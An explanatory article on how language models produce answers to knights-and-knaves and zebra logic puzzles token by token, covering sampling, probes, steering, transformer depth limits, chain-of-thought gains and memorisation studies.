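# How a language model settles on an answer to a logic puzzle, one token at a time

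## Logic puzzles, tokens and what it means to settle on an answer

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Given a logic puzzle, it usually writes some lines of reasoning and then a solution. It produces both one small piece of text at a time, adding each piece to the text it reads before writing the next. No step in this procedure marks the moment when the model settles on an answer. The model may work out the solution only as it writes the reasoning, or the solution may already exist inside the model, in some form, before the first word appears. In the second case, the reasoning justifies an answer that it did not help find, and researchers call such reasoning post-hoc. Logic puzzles are well suited to studying post-hoc reasoning because their right answers are indisputable and a short program can check them.

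### Tokens, steps and hidden states

The pieces of text are called tokens, and each is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Most common English words are one token each, while words in other languages are split into more pieces. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, for example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title.

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. One run of the network to produce these probabilities is a step, also called a forward pass. Software then selects a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the reply. The whole process is called autoregressive generation. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with the question of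 who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" is a probable first token, and once it has been added to the text, "Darwin" becomes a probable next one. This works whether or not the model has "Charles Darwin" stored as a complete reply.

The network that turns text into probabilities consists of layers stacked one on another. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer then adds an adjustment to those numbers. The hidden state at a given token and layer is the list as it stands at that point. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) examines three models with 32 or 48 layers, whose hidden states each contain several thousand numbers. When a model has read the last token of a puzzle but not yet written anything, it already has dozens of hidden states for that token alone. Asking whether the answer is already present in the model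 means asking what information those numbers carry.

### Direct answers, chains of thought and reasoning models

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer, and a direct answer is one given without it. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) warn in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* that capable models may write out their reasoning even when told to answer directly. Anyone testing what a model can do without written reasoning therefore has to check that its output contains none.

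How readily a model reasons in writing depends on its training. Developers first train a network to predict the next token across billions of tokens of text. They then train it on instructions paired with suitable responses, and after that on pairs of responses, one of which a person or another model preferred. The result is an ordinary chat model, which can write a chain of thought when the prompt invites it. To make a reasoning model, developers then use reinforcement learning on tasks with a clear right answer, such as mathematics or logic puzzles, to make correct responses more probable. Such a model writes at length before it answers. Reasoning models were new when *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) tested models on logic puzzles, and OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the leading examples. The distinction between chat and reasoning models has since become less clear, and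 Jurafsky and Martin describe modern models as producing chains of thought by default.

*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) reprints a sample of this kind of writing from a small reasoning model with extra training on logic. The sample opens with "Okay, so I'm trying to solve this logic puzzle", restates the rules, and then analyzes the speakers' statements one at a time. It reads like somebody thinking aloud, but it may not be a record of how the model reached its answer.

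The training gives only weak grounds for that. In the puzzle training that *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) describes, the reward depends on whether the output labels its thinking and answer separately and whether the final solution is correct. A response that reaches the correct solution by luck, through a bad argument, gets the same reward as a sound one. Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) reward the argument itself. In *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, they use a logic solver to check the intermediate steps during training. It penalises contradictions, rewards deductions that add something new, and tests whether the steps are compatible with the final solution. This makes the written argument more likely to be valid, but it doesn't show when the model settled on its answer, since a model could write a valid argument for a conclusion it already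 had.

### The puzzles

Most of the puzzles in what follows take place on an island where every inhabitant is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. The logician Raymond Smullyan gave them their name in a book of 1978. The solver hears a few statements and has to work out who is what. One example will serve throughout:

- Ana says: "Ben is a knave."
- Ben says: "Ana and Cy are both knaves."
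- Cy says: "Ana is a knave."

Suppose first that Ana is a knave. Her statement is then false, so Ben is a knight. Knights tell the truth, so Ana and Cy are both knaves, as Ben claims. But Cy said that Ana is a knave, which would be true. Knaves cannot say anything true, so Ana cannot be a knave.

So Ana is a knight. Her statement is true, which makes Ben a knave. Ben's claim that Ana and Cy are both knaves must then be false, and it is, because Ana is a knight. Cy called Ana a knave, which is also false, so Cy is a knave. The solution is that Ana is a knight and Ben and Cy are knaves.

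The same thing fits on one line. Xie and colleagues state the rule of the island as an equivalence: each person is a knight if and only if that person's statement is true. Write A for "Ana is a knight", B and C likewise for Ben and Cy, ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", and ⇔ for "if and only if". The puzzle becomes

(A ⇔ ¬B) ∧ (B ⇔ (¬A ∧ ¬C)) ∧ (C ⇔ ¬A)

Three people with two possible types each give eight combinations, and only one makes the whole line true.

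A solver who starts with the wrong branch writes "Ben is a knight" on the way to a solution in which Ben is a knave. This is harmless for a person working with a pencil, but it may not be for a language model, because each word it produces depends on the words it has already written.

The other common type is the zebra puzzle, or logic grid puzzle. It has a row of houses and several categories, such as name, drink and hobby. The solver must give each house one value from every category, without repeats, using clues like "Arnold is not in the first house". Lin and colleagues build their puzzles so that exactly one arrangement fits the clues. The number of possible arrangements grows very fast with the size of the puzzle, and three houses with four categories already allow 1,296.

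### Four meanings of "chosen in advance"

In twenty questions, a player makes a choice in advance by picking an object before the first question. When people say that a language model made a choice in advance, they could be making at least four different claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

An answer may have been *determined*, meaning that the process has no randomness in it. If the software always takes the most probable token, the wording of the puzzle fixes every word that follows, including the answer. We can test this by running the same prompt again under the same settings and comparing the outputs. But we learn very little from matching outputs about when the model works out the answer, since a determined answer may still have to be computed step by step, as in long division.

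Even when tokens are drawn at random, an answer can be *predictable*, meaning that nearly every continuation leads to it. Resampling tests this by restarting generation many times from the same point and counting the final answers. Sadeghi and Becker use a small version of this test on factual questions. They take one answer by the most probable route and five by random draws. When all six are wrong, they call the error confident if at least four of the draws repeat the first answer, and uncertain if at most two do.

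Competent solvers all reach the same answer to a puzzle with a single solution, so if 98 runs in 100 end with Ana as a knight, the model may simply have reasoned correctly 98 times. Agreement on a wrong answer is more suggestive, though a recurring mistake in the reasoning would also produce it.

The claim that an answer was *readable* concerns the hidden state. Researchers test it with a probe, a small classifier that they train to read a property from hidden states. In its simplest form, a probe is a list of weights, w, as long as the hidden state h. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a score, w·h, which might be high for "Ana is a knight" and low for "Ana is a knave". To build such a probe, researchers would run the model on thousands of puzzles, save the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, and label each state with the verdict on Ana that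 the model went on to give. They would use some of the labelled states to fit w and the rest to check whether the probe works on puzzles that were not used to fit w.

What a probe can show depends on the position at which it reads. Sadeghi and Becker read one of theirs at the last token of the prompt, before any answer exists. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) trains separate probes at nine positions, from just before generation to the token where the decision appears. That decision is whether to call an external tool, a much simpler choice than a puzzle's solution, but the same method can be applied to puzzles unchanged.

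The choice of label matters too. A probe may be detecting the correct solution or the solution the model will give. These are the same on puzzles the model gets right, so only puzzles it gets wrong can distinguish them.

Even a very accurate probe shows only that the information is present. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that probes can succeed on hidden states that have no causal connection to the output. For example, suppose that in some collection of island puzzles the first speaker is usually a knight when the opening statement is an accusation. A probe could then predict the verdict on Ana well above chance by detecting the accusation, even if the model had not worked anything out.

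The remaining claim is that the early answer was *causal*, meaning that a hidden state standing for the answer caused both the answer and the words leading up to it. This is usually what people mean when they call written reasoning a rationalisation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, stress that being able to read the answer from a hidden state does not establish this claim. A probe establishes a correlation, which is equally consistent with some earlier factor influencing both the hidden state and the output. Testing the causal claim requires changing the hidden state and checking whether the output changes.

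In steering, researchers alter a model's hidden states while it generates text and observe how the text changes. A common method takes the average hidden state over runs that ended one way, subtracts the average over runs that ended the other way, and adds the difference, scaled by a chosen strength, to the hidden state in a new run. *Therefore I am. I Think* calculates this difference from states that precede any reasoning, then adds it to encourage a tool call or subtracts it to suppress one. With the island puzzle, an experimenter would push the state towards "Ana is a knave" before the model writes its first word, then read both the reasoning and the verdict.

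After changing the model's internal state, we need to check both the written reasoning and the verdict, because the claim is about both. If the verdict flips while the reasoning still supports Ana being a knight, the state affects the answer but did not produce the argument. If both flip, the state shaped the reasoning, but the verdict may have changed only because the reasoning did. To find out whether the state also affects the verdict directly, we need another run that changes the state while holding the written reasoning fixed.

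Steering has a weakness too, because a strong enough push can produce hidden states that no real input would produce. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that steering can even work by changing numbers that are the same for every input, which the model cannot be using to tell one puzzle from another. A stricter test, the interchange intervention, copies in a hidden state from a different real run. This requires a second puzzle with a different solution. For example, changing Ben's statement to "Ana and Cy are of different types" makes Ana the knave and Ben and Cy knights. (Xie and colleagues have software that generates such variants automatically, for other purposes.) If copying a state from the second puzzle into the original run, at the same token and layer, makes the model argue that Ana is a knave and conclude that she is one, that is much stronger evidence that the early answer is a cause.

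Experiments of this sort usually report averages over many puzzles. It is harder to tell whether the model would have answered differently in one particular run, and Joshi and colleagues regard claims of that kind as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Saying that a model "had already made up its mind" in a single chain of thought is one such claim.

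## How each word is chosen and fed back to the model

Suppose a model has read the island puzzle and begun its reply with "Ana is a". The next word will almost certainly be "knight" or "knave". The model repeats the same process for each word, so we only need to follow it once.

### From text to scores

The text here includes the instructions, the puzzle and the three words of the reply. Software cuts it into tokens and replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary, a fixed list that typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The model's layers then turn these numbers into hidden states.

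Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. From the hidden state at each position, the layer computes three shorter lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at the current position, entry by entry, with the key at each position up to and including that one, and adds the products to get one number per position. It then converts these numbers into weights that sum to one and uses the weights to average the values. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example with the text "refund order please". The weights at the last word are about 0.31, 0.44 and 0.25, so the result mixes information from all three words. In the puzzle, the same operation lets the state at "a" draw on what Ben and Cy said dozens of tokens earlier.

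Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden states at the puzzle's tokens don't change after the model reads them. Anything the model works out later has to be stored in the states of later tokens.

After the last layer, the model uses only the hidden state at the final position, h, to score the candidates for the next token. Each token i in the vocabulary has its own list of weights, w_i, and a constant, b_i, both learned in training. Its score is

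z_i = w_i·h + b_i

This is the same arithmetic that a simple probe uses, so the network in effect ends in a built-in probe for every token in its vocabulary. But these probes predict the next token, which is rarely the answer to the puzzle.

### From scores to a word

Scores can be negative and don't sum to one, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

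T is the temperature, a setting the user or developer picks. Suppose "knight" scores 2.0, "knave" scores 1.0, and every other token scores low enough to ignore. At temperature 1, the two exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so "knight" gets a probability of 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. At temperature 0.5, dividing by T doubles both scores, and the probability of "knight" rises to 0.88. At temperature 2, it falls to 0.62.

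The network's computation is the same in all three cases, and "knight" is the most likely token in each. Temperature only changes how often the second most likely token is chosen instead.

When sampling, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.73 gives "knight" and a higher one gives "knave". Many systems discard all but the most probable tokens and rescale the rest before the draw. Greedy decoding skips the draw and takes "knight" every time. Setting the temperature to zero would mean dividing by zero, so software usually uses greedy decoding instead.

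The 0.73 is the probability of the word "knight" given the words before it, which is different from the model being 73% sure that Ana is a knight. If the reply had begun "Suppose Ana is a", a high probability for "knight" might reflect only a tendency to try that case first.

### What one step passes to the next

If the draw produces "knight", the software adds that token to the text, and the model processes "Ana is a knight" in the next step. The text is the same whether "knight" was much more probable than the other tokens or was drawn by luck.

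Besides the text, the keys and values carry over from one step to the next. The software stores them in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for the whole text at every step. Through the cache, something the model worked out while reading the puzzle can stay available to later steps without ever appearing in words, which matters for any claim about whether the model chose its answer in advance. The model computes the cache from the text, so it is not an independent memory. If we deleted it and ran the network over the same text again, we would get the same keys and values, apart from tiny rounding differences.

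The model cannot erase what it has already written from either the text or the cache. In *When to Think, When to Speak*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe every token as both updating the model's state and publicly committing the model to a piece of text. They train models to label some stretches as private thinking and others as speech for the user. This separates the two functions only for the user, since both kinds of text remain in what the model reads next.

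Nothing in the mechanism forces later text to be consistent with what the model has already disclosed. Wei and colleagues also write that it must be, which is reasonable to expect of a good reply. But after "Ana is a knight", the model can write "No, that's wrong", and the next step will take both the claim and the retraction as input. How strongly the earlier claim still influences the output is an empirical question, which a later section covers. Software around the model can also discard a draft and start again, and the model then works from a different text.

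### Why the cycle is neutral about advance choice

Call the prompt x and the reply y, with tokens y_1 to y_T (this T is the length of the reply, not the temperature). The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities at each step:

p(y | x) = ∏_t p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

If the model assigned the four words of "Ana is a knight" probabilities of 0.50, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.73 as it reached them, the probability of the reply opening with that sentence would be these numbers multiplied together, about 0.31.

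People sometimes take this formula to show that a language model cannot have chosen its answer in advance, because it "only predicts the next word". It shows nothing of the kind. To see why, imagine two writers who produce just two texts between them, with invented probabilities:

- "Ana is a knight. Ben is a knave." (0.6)
- "Ana is a knave. Ben is a knight." (0.4)

The first writer chooses a complete text at random before writing anything, then copies it out. The second starts with nothing in mind, writes "Ana is a", chooses the next word at random, and then works out Ben's type from Ana's. For both writers, "knight" follows "Ana is a" with probability 0.6, and "knave" is certain to follow "Ana is a knight. Ben is a". The formula gives the same numbers for both at every step, so a reader couldn't tell from any amount of their output which writer had decided first.

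*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) states that the same is true of any distribution over texts. Among all the texts that begin with a given opening, a token's probability is the share of their total probability that belongs to texts continuing with that token. When we multiply these shares for every token in a text, each denominator cancels the numerator before it, leaving the probability of the complete text. So a next-token predictor can reproduce even the writing of someone who planned every word.

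The order of the factors also doesn't have to match the order of decisions. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) points out that the left-to-right product is one of several ways to split up the same distribution. We could start with the probability that Ben is a knave, 0.6, and multiply it by the probability that Ana is a knight if he is, which is 1. The result is still 0.6, and starting the calculation with Ben doesn't show whether anyone thought of him first.

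Bachmann and Nagarajan note that the argument shows that a suitable predictor exists, but not that training will find it. They built a path-finding task on which ordinary next-token training fails. We can't tell from the formula whether a real model plans. To find out, we have to look inside the model or intervene on it.

Multiplying token probabilities is also the basis of a well-known argument that long chains of reasoning are bound to fail. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that 200 tokens in a row are all right is 0.99^200, or about 13%. Bachmann and Nagarajan present this argument for a task with a single correct text. A logic puzzle has a single correct solution, but a model can write many texts that reach it, including some that make mistakes and then correct them. The probability of one particular text is therefore usually the wrong thing to calculate for a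 puzzle.

### The probability of an answer

What we want is the probability of reaching a given answer by any route. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, write a for the answer and z for the reasoning before it, and add up over every possible z:

p(a | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(a | x, z)

Each term is the probability of writing that reasoning, multiplied by the probability of giving the answer after it.

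Here is a small version for the island puzzle, again with invented numbers. The model opens with "Suppose Ana is a knight" with probability 0.6, and from there it reaches the right solution in 95% of cases. Otherwise it opens with "Suppose Ana is a knave", and from there it succeeds in 80% of cases. Before it writes anything, the probability of the right answer is

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.57 + 0.32 = 0.89

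If the draw then produces the second opening, the probability drops to 0.80, because with these numbers this model goes wrong more often after that opening. Supposing that Ana is a knave is still a good way to start, so the model has not made a mistake at this point.

The 0.89 is also the average of 0.95 and 0.80, weighted by how often each opening occurs. Likewise, at every point in a sampled text, the probability of an answer equals the average of its probabilities after each possible next token, weighted by how likely each token is. An opening can therefore lower the chance of the right answer only if some other opening would have raised it.

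Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, define this quantity at every point in a chain of thought as the probability of each possible answer given the reasoning so far. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a real model, because there are too many possible continuations. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 continuations of just 20 tokens. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues therefore estimate the quantity by resampling, and measure how it changes.

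The probability that a model reaches the right answer after reasoning is easy to confuse with the probability that it gives the right answer directly. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) notes that summing over all the reasoning a model might write does not give the same result as making it answer with no reasoning. The model in our example might have a 0.55 chance of getting the puzzle right if it had to answer at once, and a 0.89 chance if it could reason first. Both figures describe the model before it has written a word, so "the answer it had at the start" could refer to either.

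The answer that greedy decoding gives can differ from the answer with the highest total probability. For example, a model might have three possible openings for its solution, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If the first always leads to a wrong answer and the other two always lead to the right one, the right answer has a probability of 0.6, but greedy decoding always takes the first opening and gets the puzzle wrong. Sampling many chains of thought and taking the most common answer, a method called self-consistency, would usually get it right. Arzhantsev and colleagues explain that repeated samples estimate the total support for each answer, while a single chain shows one route.

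### Why greedy decoding can still vary

Under greedy decoding, a model should always give the same reply to the same puzzle prompt, but in practice the reply can vary between runs.

Rounding can make a model give different outputs for the same prompt. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Other users' requests can therefore change the last digits of a model's scores. This usually makes no difference, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that it can reverse the order of the top two tokens when their scores are nearly tied, after which the model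 chooses each later token based on a different text.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, measured how often this happens for one prompt. The company asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company replaced the relevant routines with ones whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 replies matched. The new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

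The flip in Feynman's birthplace was harmless because both versions are true, but other flips change final answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran greedy decoding under 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of up to 9% when the computer stored numbers in a common 16-bit format. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared. The cause isn't specific to mathematics, and a long chain of thought about a puzzle offers just as many chances for a near tie.

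When a hosted model gives two different solutions to the same puzzle at temperature zero, other users' requests in the same batch may have changed the rounding errors in its calculations. The difference therefore doesn't show that the model was undecided in any meaningful sense. But changing the batch doesn't always change the output. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt alone and in four kinds of batch, and only one of the four changed the text, starting at token 58.

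### Determined, but not yet represented

If greedy decoding gives the same text every time, ignoring rounding, then the answer to the puzzle is determined before the model writes a word. Does that mean the answer is already somewhere in the model?

An answer can be determined from the outset without being encoded in the model's hidden states, and sampling provides the clearest example. The "random" numbers that software uses to draw tokens come from a fixed procedure that starts from a number called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model with the same prompt, seed and arithmetic must produce the same text. Both produce the same first token, so they receive the same text at the second step and produce the same token again, and so on. One seed might lead the model to the right solution and another to a wrong one. In each case, the seed and the prompt determine the answer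 from the outset. But the network never receives the seed, so its hidden states after reading the puzzle are identical in both cases. They may encode that the right solution is likely, but they cannot encode which solution a particular run will reach.

Greedy decoding removes the seed, and with it this barrier. The prompt and the network's weights now determine the answer, so the hidden states at the end of the prompt could encode it, but they don't have to. The first step only has to produce one token, perhaps "Suppose", and the model can do that without having worked out anything about Ana. It may not compute the contradiction that settles her type until 80 tokens later, using sentences it has written in the meantime. Whether one step could do the whole deduction depends on how much a single step can compute, which the next section covers.

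There is some evidence from tasks other than logic that writing can bring out information already in the prompt. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave a Qwen model 1,024 image captions from Wikipedia, without the images, and asked it to imagine each scene. They then checked whether captions of similar-looking pictures had similar hidden states, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The states scored 0.184 when averaged over the prompt's tokens and 0.410 when averaged over the tokens the model wrote. The caption's visual content was therefore much easier to find in the hidden states once the model had started describing the scene.

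This measure compares how the states are arranged, so a low score doesn't prove that the prompt's states lacked the information. A trained probe might have recovered it. Describing a scene is also very different from deducing who is lying. The equivalent test for a puzzle is to train a probe to predict the verdict from the state at the last token of the prompt.

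## What a single step can work out, and why the order of writing matters

A model that answers the island puzzle directly has to say almost at once whether Ana is a knave. The deduction starts by supposing that she is and ends in a contradiction. It has several stages, and each uses the result of the one before. Whether the model can complete them all in one step depends on how its layers connect.

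Each layer can use only what the layer below it computed, at the current token and all earlier ones, so information in a single step only moves upwards. In a model with 32 layers, a single step can't carry out a chain of dependent operations longer than those layers allow, however long the prompt is. The key-value cache doesn't remove this limit, because the tenth layer at a new token can only use what the ninth layer produced at earlier tokens.

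The model can get around this limit by writing tokens. Suppose it writes "then Ben is a knight". It may have needed every layer to reach that conclusion, but the words now enter the bottom layer as input, and the next step has another 32 layers to build on them. A 200-token reply can therefore contain a chain of dependent operations up to 200 times as long as a single step allows.

We can't calculate from the number of layers how many islanders a model can handle in a single step, because each layer performs many operations in parallel and some problems have shortcuts. Take a simpler puzzle: "Ana tells the truth. Ben says Ana lies. Cy says Ben lies. Dee says Cy tells the truth. Does Dee tell the truth?" We could work along the chain one person at a time, or we could count the accusations of lying. Each accusation reverses the verdict, so Dee tells the truth exactly when the count is even,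 and here it is two. For a long chain, counting takes far fewer stages than following each link. How much a model can work out in a single step therefore depends on which shortcuts exist and whether it learned them in training.

### What theorists have proved

A transformer is a network built from attention layers. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) compared one step of a transformer with a circuit. A circuit is a network of simple gates that turn ones and zeros into other ones and zeros, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. They assumed that the number of layers stays fixed as the input length n grows, and that the precision of the model's numbers grows only in proportion to log n. Under these assumptions, a circuit of constant depth can compute anything the transformer computes in one step, with a number of gates that grows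 no faster than some fixed power of n. The circuit also needs threshold gates, which output a one when enough of their inputs are ones.

Most theorists believe that circuits of this kind cannot solve every problem that an ordinary program solves in reasonable time, but nobody has proved it. The limit on transformers depends on this belief.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assumes, more strictly, that precision stays constant as the input grows. Under that assumption, constant-depth circuits without threshold gates can reproduce one step. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that such circuits cannot compute parity, which means telling whether a string contains an even or odd number of ones. A transformer that fits these assumptions therefore cannot solve the chains of liars at every length without writing something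 down, and this conclusion relies on no unproven conjecture.

Li and colleagues also proved that if a transformer can write T tokens before it answers, it can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve, provided that its hidden states lengthen in proportion to log n. Roughly, each token records the output of one gate, and later steps look up the values they need. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal showed how the gain depends on the number of tokens written. If that number grows like log n, the transformer gains little. If it grows in proportion to n, the transformer can follow any process with a fixed set of states through a sequence, including who is lying at each point in a chain. If it can grow like any fixed power of n, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that ordinary programs solve in polynomial time.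 The last two results assume a slightly modified way of rescaling the numbers between layers.

These results describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't rule out solving any particular puzzle in a single step. A three-person puzzle has only eight possible assignments. A fixed network could test all eight at once, checking three equivalences for each, and then pick the one that passed, which should take only a few layers. Eight people have 256 possible assignments, which may still be manageable. Twenty people have more than a million, and a model whose hidden states contain a few thousand numbers can't realistically test them all at once.

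The theorems also concern weights a transformer could have, which training may never find. The positive results about writing don't cover every puzzle either. Xie and colleagues point out that island puzzles are a form of the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method for it that stays fast as the problems grow. If no such method exists, some families of large puzzles need chains of thought that grow faster than any fixed power of the puzzle's size. For puzzles of the size people usually give to models, we have to measure how much the writing helps.

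### Accuracy with and without written reasoning

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested two small chat models on 25 tasks. They asked for step-by-step reasoning in one condition and only the answer in the other, where the models wrote about one token. The tasks include Web of Lies, which consists of chains of truth-tellers and liars like the one above, and Logical Deduction, which gives clues about the order of three, five or seven objects and asks which object is in a certain place. The table shows the percentage of right answers and the score from guessing.

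| Task | Guessing | Llama 3.1 8B, direct | Llama 3.1 8B, reasoned | Qwen 2.5 7B, direct | Qwen 2.5 7B, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Lies | 50 | 51 | 92 | 58 | 95 |
| Logical Deduction, 3 objects | 33 | 51 | 74 | 76 | 88 |
| Logical Deduction, 5 objects | 20 | 37 | 51 | 54 | 65 |
| Logical Deduction, 7 objects | 14 | 30 | 42 | 50 | 52 |

On Web of Lies, direct answers are little better than chance, and writing out the reasoning fixes nearly all of the errors. We would expect this from a task where one missed accusation reverses the answer. Logical Deduction is more forgiving, since a single clue can rule out several objects, and the models do much better than chance without writing anything. Reasoning also helps less there. With seven objects, Qwen wrote 426 tokens on average and gained only two percentage points.

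A newer model gains more from writing out its reasoning on the same task. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested Qwen3.5-4B on the versions with five and seven objects. On a pilot set, the model got 58% right when it answered directly and 85% when it wrote out its reasoning first, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

Han and colleagues also built a synthetic deduction task in which each candidate appears once, in the same role and at a random place, so that surface cues don't reveal the answer. Llama-3.1-8B got 17.8% right when answering directly, about the same as guessing (17.9%), and 51.1% with reasoning. The items were only two levels deep and the model has 32 layers, so it probably didn't fail for lack of layers. More likely, its training didn't teach it to do this sort of deduction without writing.

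*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used two tasks that require many steps, with later steps depending on earlier ones. The first asks whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence (parity). The second gives a list of one-way links that form either one large loop or two loops half that size, and asks whether a path leads from one given point to another. Direct answers were close to random on both tasks.

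Xu and colleagues take this to agree with the theorems about the limits of transformers, but the agreement is better for the loops than for parity. Theorists believe that constant-depth threshold circuits cannot follow a path link by link, at least when the path can be of unlimited length. These circuits can compute parity, however, because threshold gates can count. Only the stricter theorem of Li and colleagues, which assumes constant precision, rules parity out. A model that fails at parity on sequences of moderate length may simply not have learned to count precisely enough.

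Another experiment suggests that models may write longer chains of thought than they need. Mehrafarin and Konstas took hidden states from a model's chain of thought and copied them, one at a time, into the last token of the prompt that asked for a direct answer. For each question, they calculated a direction from the states that had led to the right answer and those that had not, then turned the prompt's hidden state towards it before the model wrote anything. The average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B over the 25 tasks rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for ordinary reasoning, and its replies were about 19 tokens long, compared with 197 for the full chains.

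But the experimenters needed both the finished chain and the correct answer to find each direction, so the direction may largely have contained the answer already. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy went back to 46%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model could have reached these answers from the prompt alone.

Even models that reason in writing struggle with larger puzzles. In *ZebraLogic*, Lin and colleagues found that accuracy fell steeply as the number of possible arrangements grew. Larger models and more computation at answer time did not remove the decline. They tested models from early 2025 or before, so the puzzle sizes at which those models failed are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

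### Training a model to answer at once

If models do badly at direct answers because they never learned to give them, training should help. Xie and colleagues tried this with island puzzles. Before any extra training, the best ordinary chat models of 2024 solved at most 70% of two-person puzzles and 11% of eight-person puzzles. A solution counted only if it got every islander's type right, so guessing would solve 25% of the two-person puzzles and 0.4% of the eight-person ones. The models were not asked to reason in these tests, though some may have reasoned in writing anyway.

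The researchers then fine-tuned two models, meaning they trained them further on examples of one task. In one version, each example was a puzzle and its solution. In the other, each example also included reasoning written by a program that assumes a type for one islander after another and goes back when it reaches a contradiction. Most training sets had 1,000 puzzles that all had the same number of people, and the models were tested on different puzzles.

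Training on solutions alone worked surprisingly well. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Llama3-8B, trained the same way, solved 87% of three-person puzzles, although the training set had none of that size.

The model still took more than one step to produce these replies, because it lists its verdicts one after another and can use earlier ones to work out later ones. Once it has written that Ana is a knight, Ben's type follows from her statement, and Cy's from his. Only the first verdict has no earlier results to build on, since the few words before it are fixed formatting. To solve 87% of the puzzles, Llama3-8B must have got the first verdict right at least 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So a small model can work out much of a three-person puzzle without writing any reasoning. The 52%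 on eight-person puzzles is weaker evidence of this, because a guess at the first verdict would already be right half the time.

A model could also score well on puzzles it has seen because it has memorised their solutions. To test this, Xie and colleagues made small changes to puzzles that changed the solution, such as replacing one islander's statement. Their memorisation score is the share of all puzzles that a model solves in the original form but not after the change. A model that solved 90 of 100 puzzles, but only 40 of those 90 in altered form, would score 50%. The trained models scored about 50% on the eight-person puzzles from their own training sets. Changes to the wording alone, such as new names or a different order of statements, reduced accuracy less. Reversing the roles, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, reduced accuracy almost to zero.

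The models had therefore memorised a lot, but they had also learned something more general. Training on puzzles of one size generally improved accuracy on other sizes. As training went on, Llama3-8B memorised more puzzles overall but failed on a smaller share of the altered versions of puzzles it could solve. It got better at new puzzles even when every solution in the training set had at least one islander's type wrong, possibly because the other verdicts in each solution were right. GPT-4o-mini did not improve under those conditions, but it did when no more than half of the solutions contained errors.

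Training on solutions alone did not consistently make GPT-4o-mini memorise more than training with reasoning did. Training with reasoning generally led to higher accuracy on new puzzles, especially with 10,000 examples. However, Llama3-8B struggled to learn from 1,000 or fewer worked examples. After training on eight-person puzzles with reasoning, GPT-4o-mini sometimes looped through assumptions and contradictions on two-person puzzles without reaching a conclusion.

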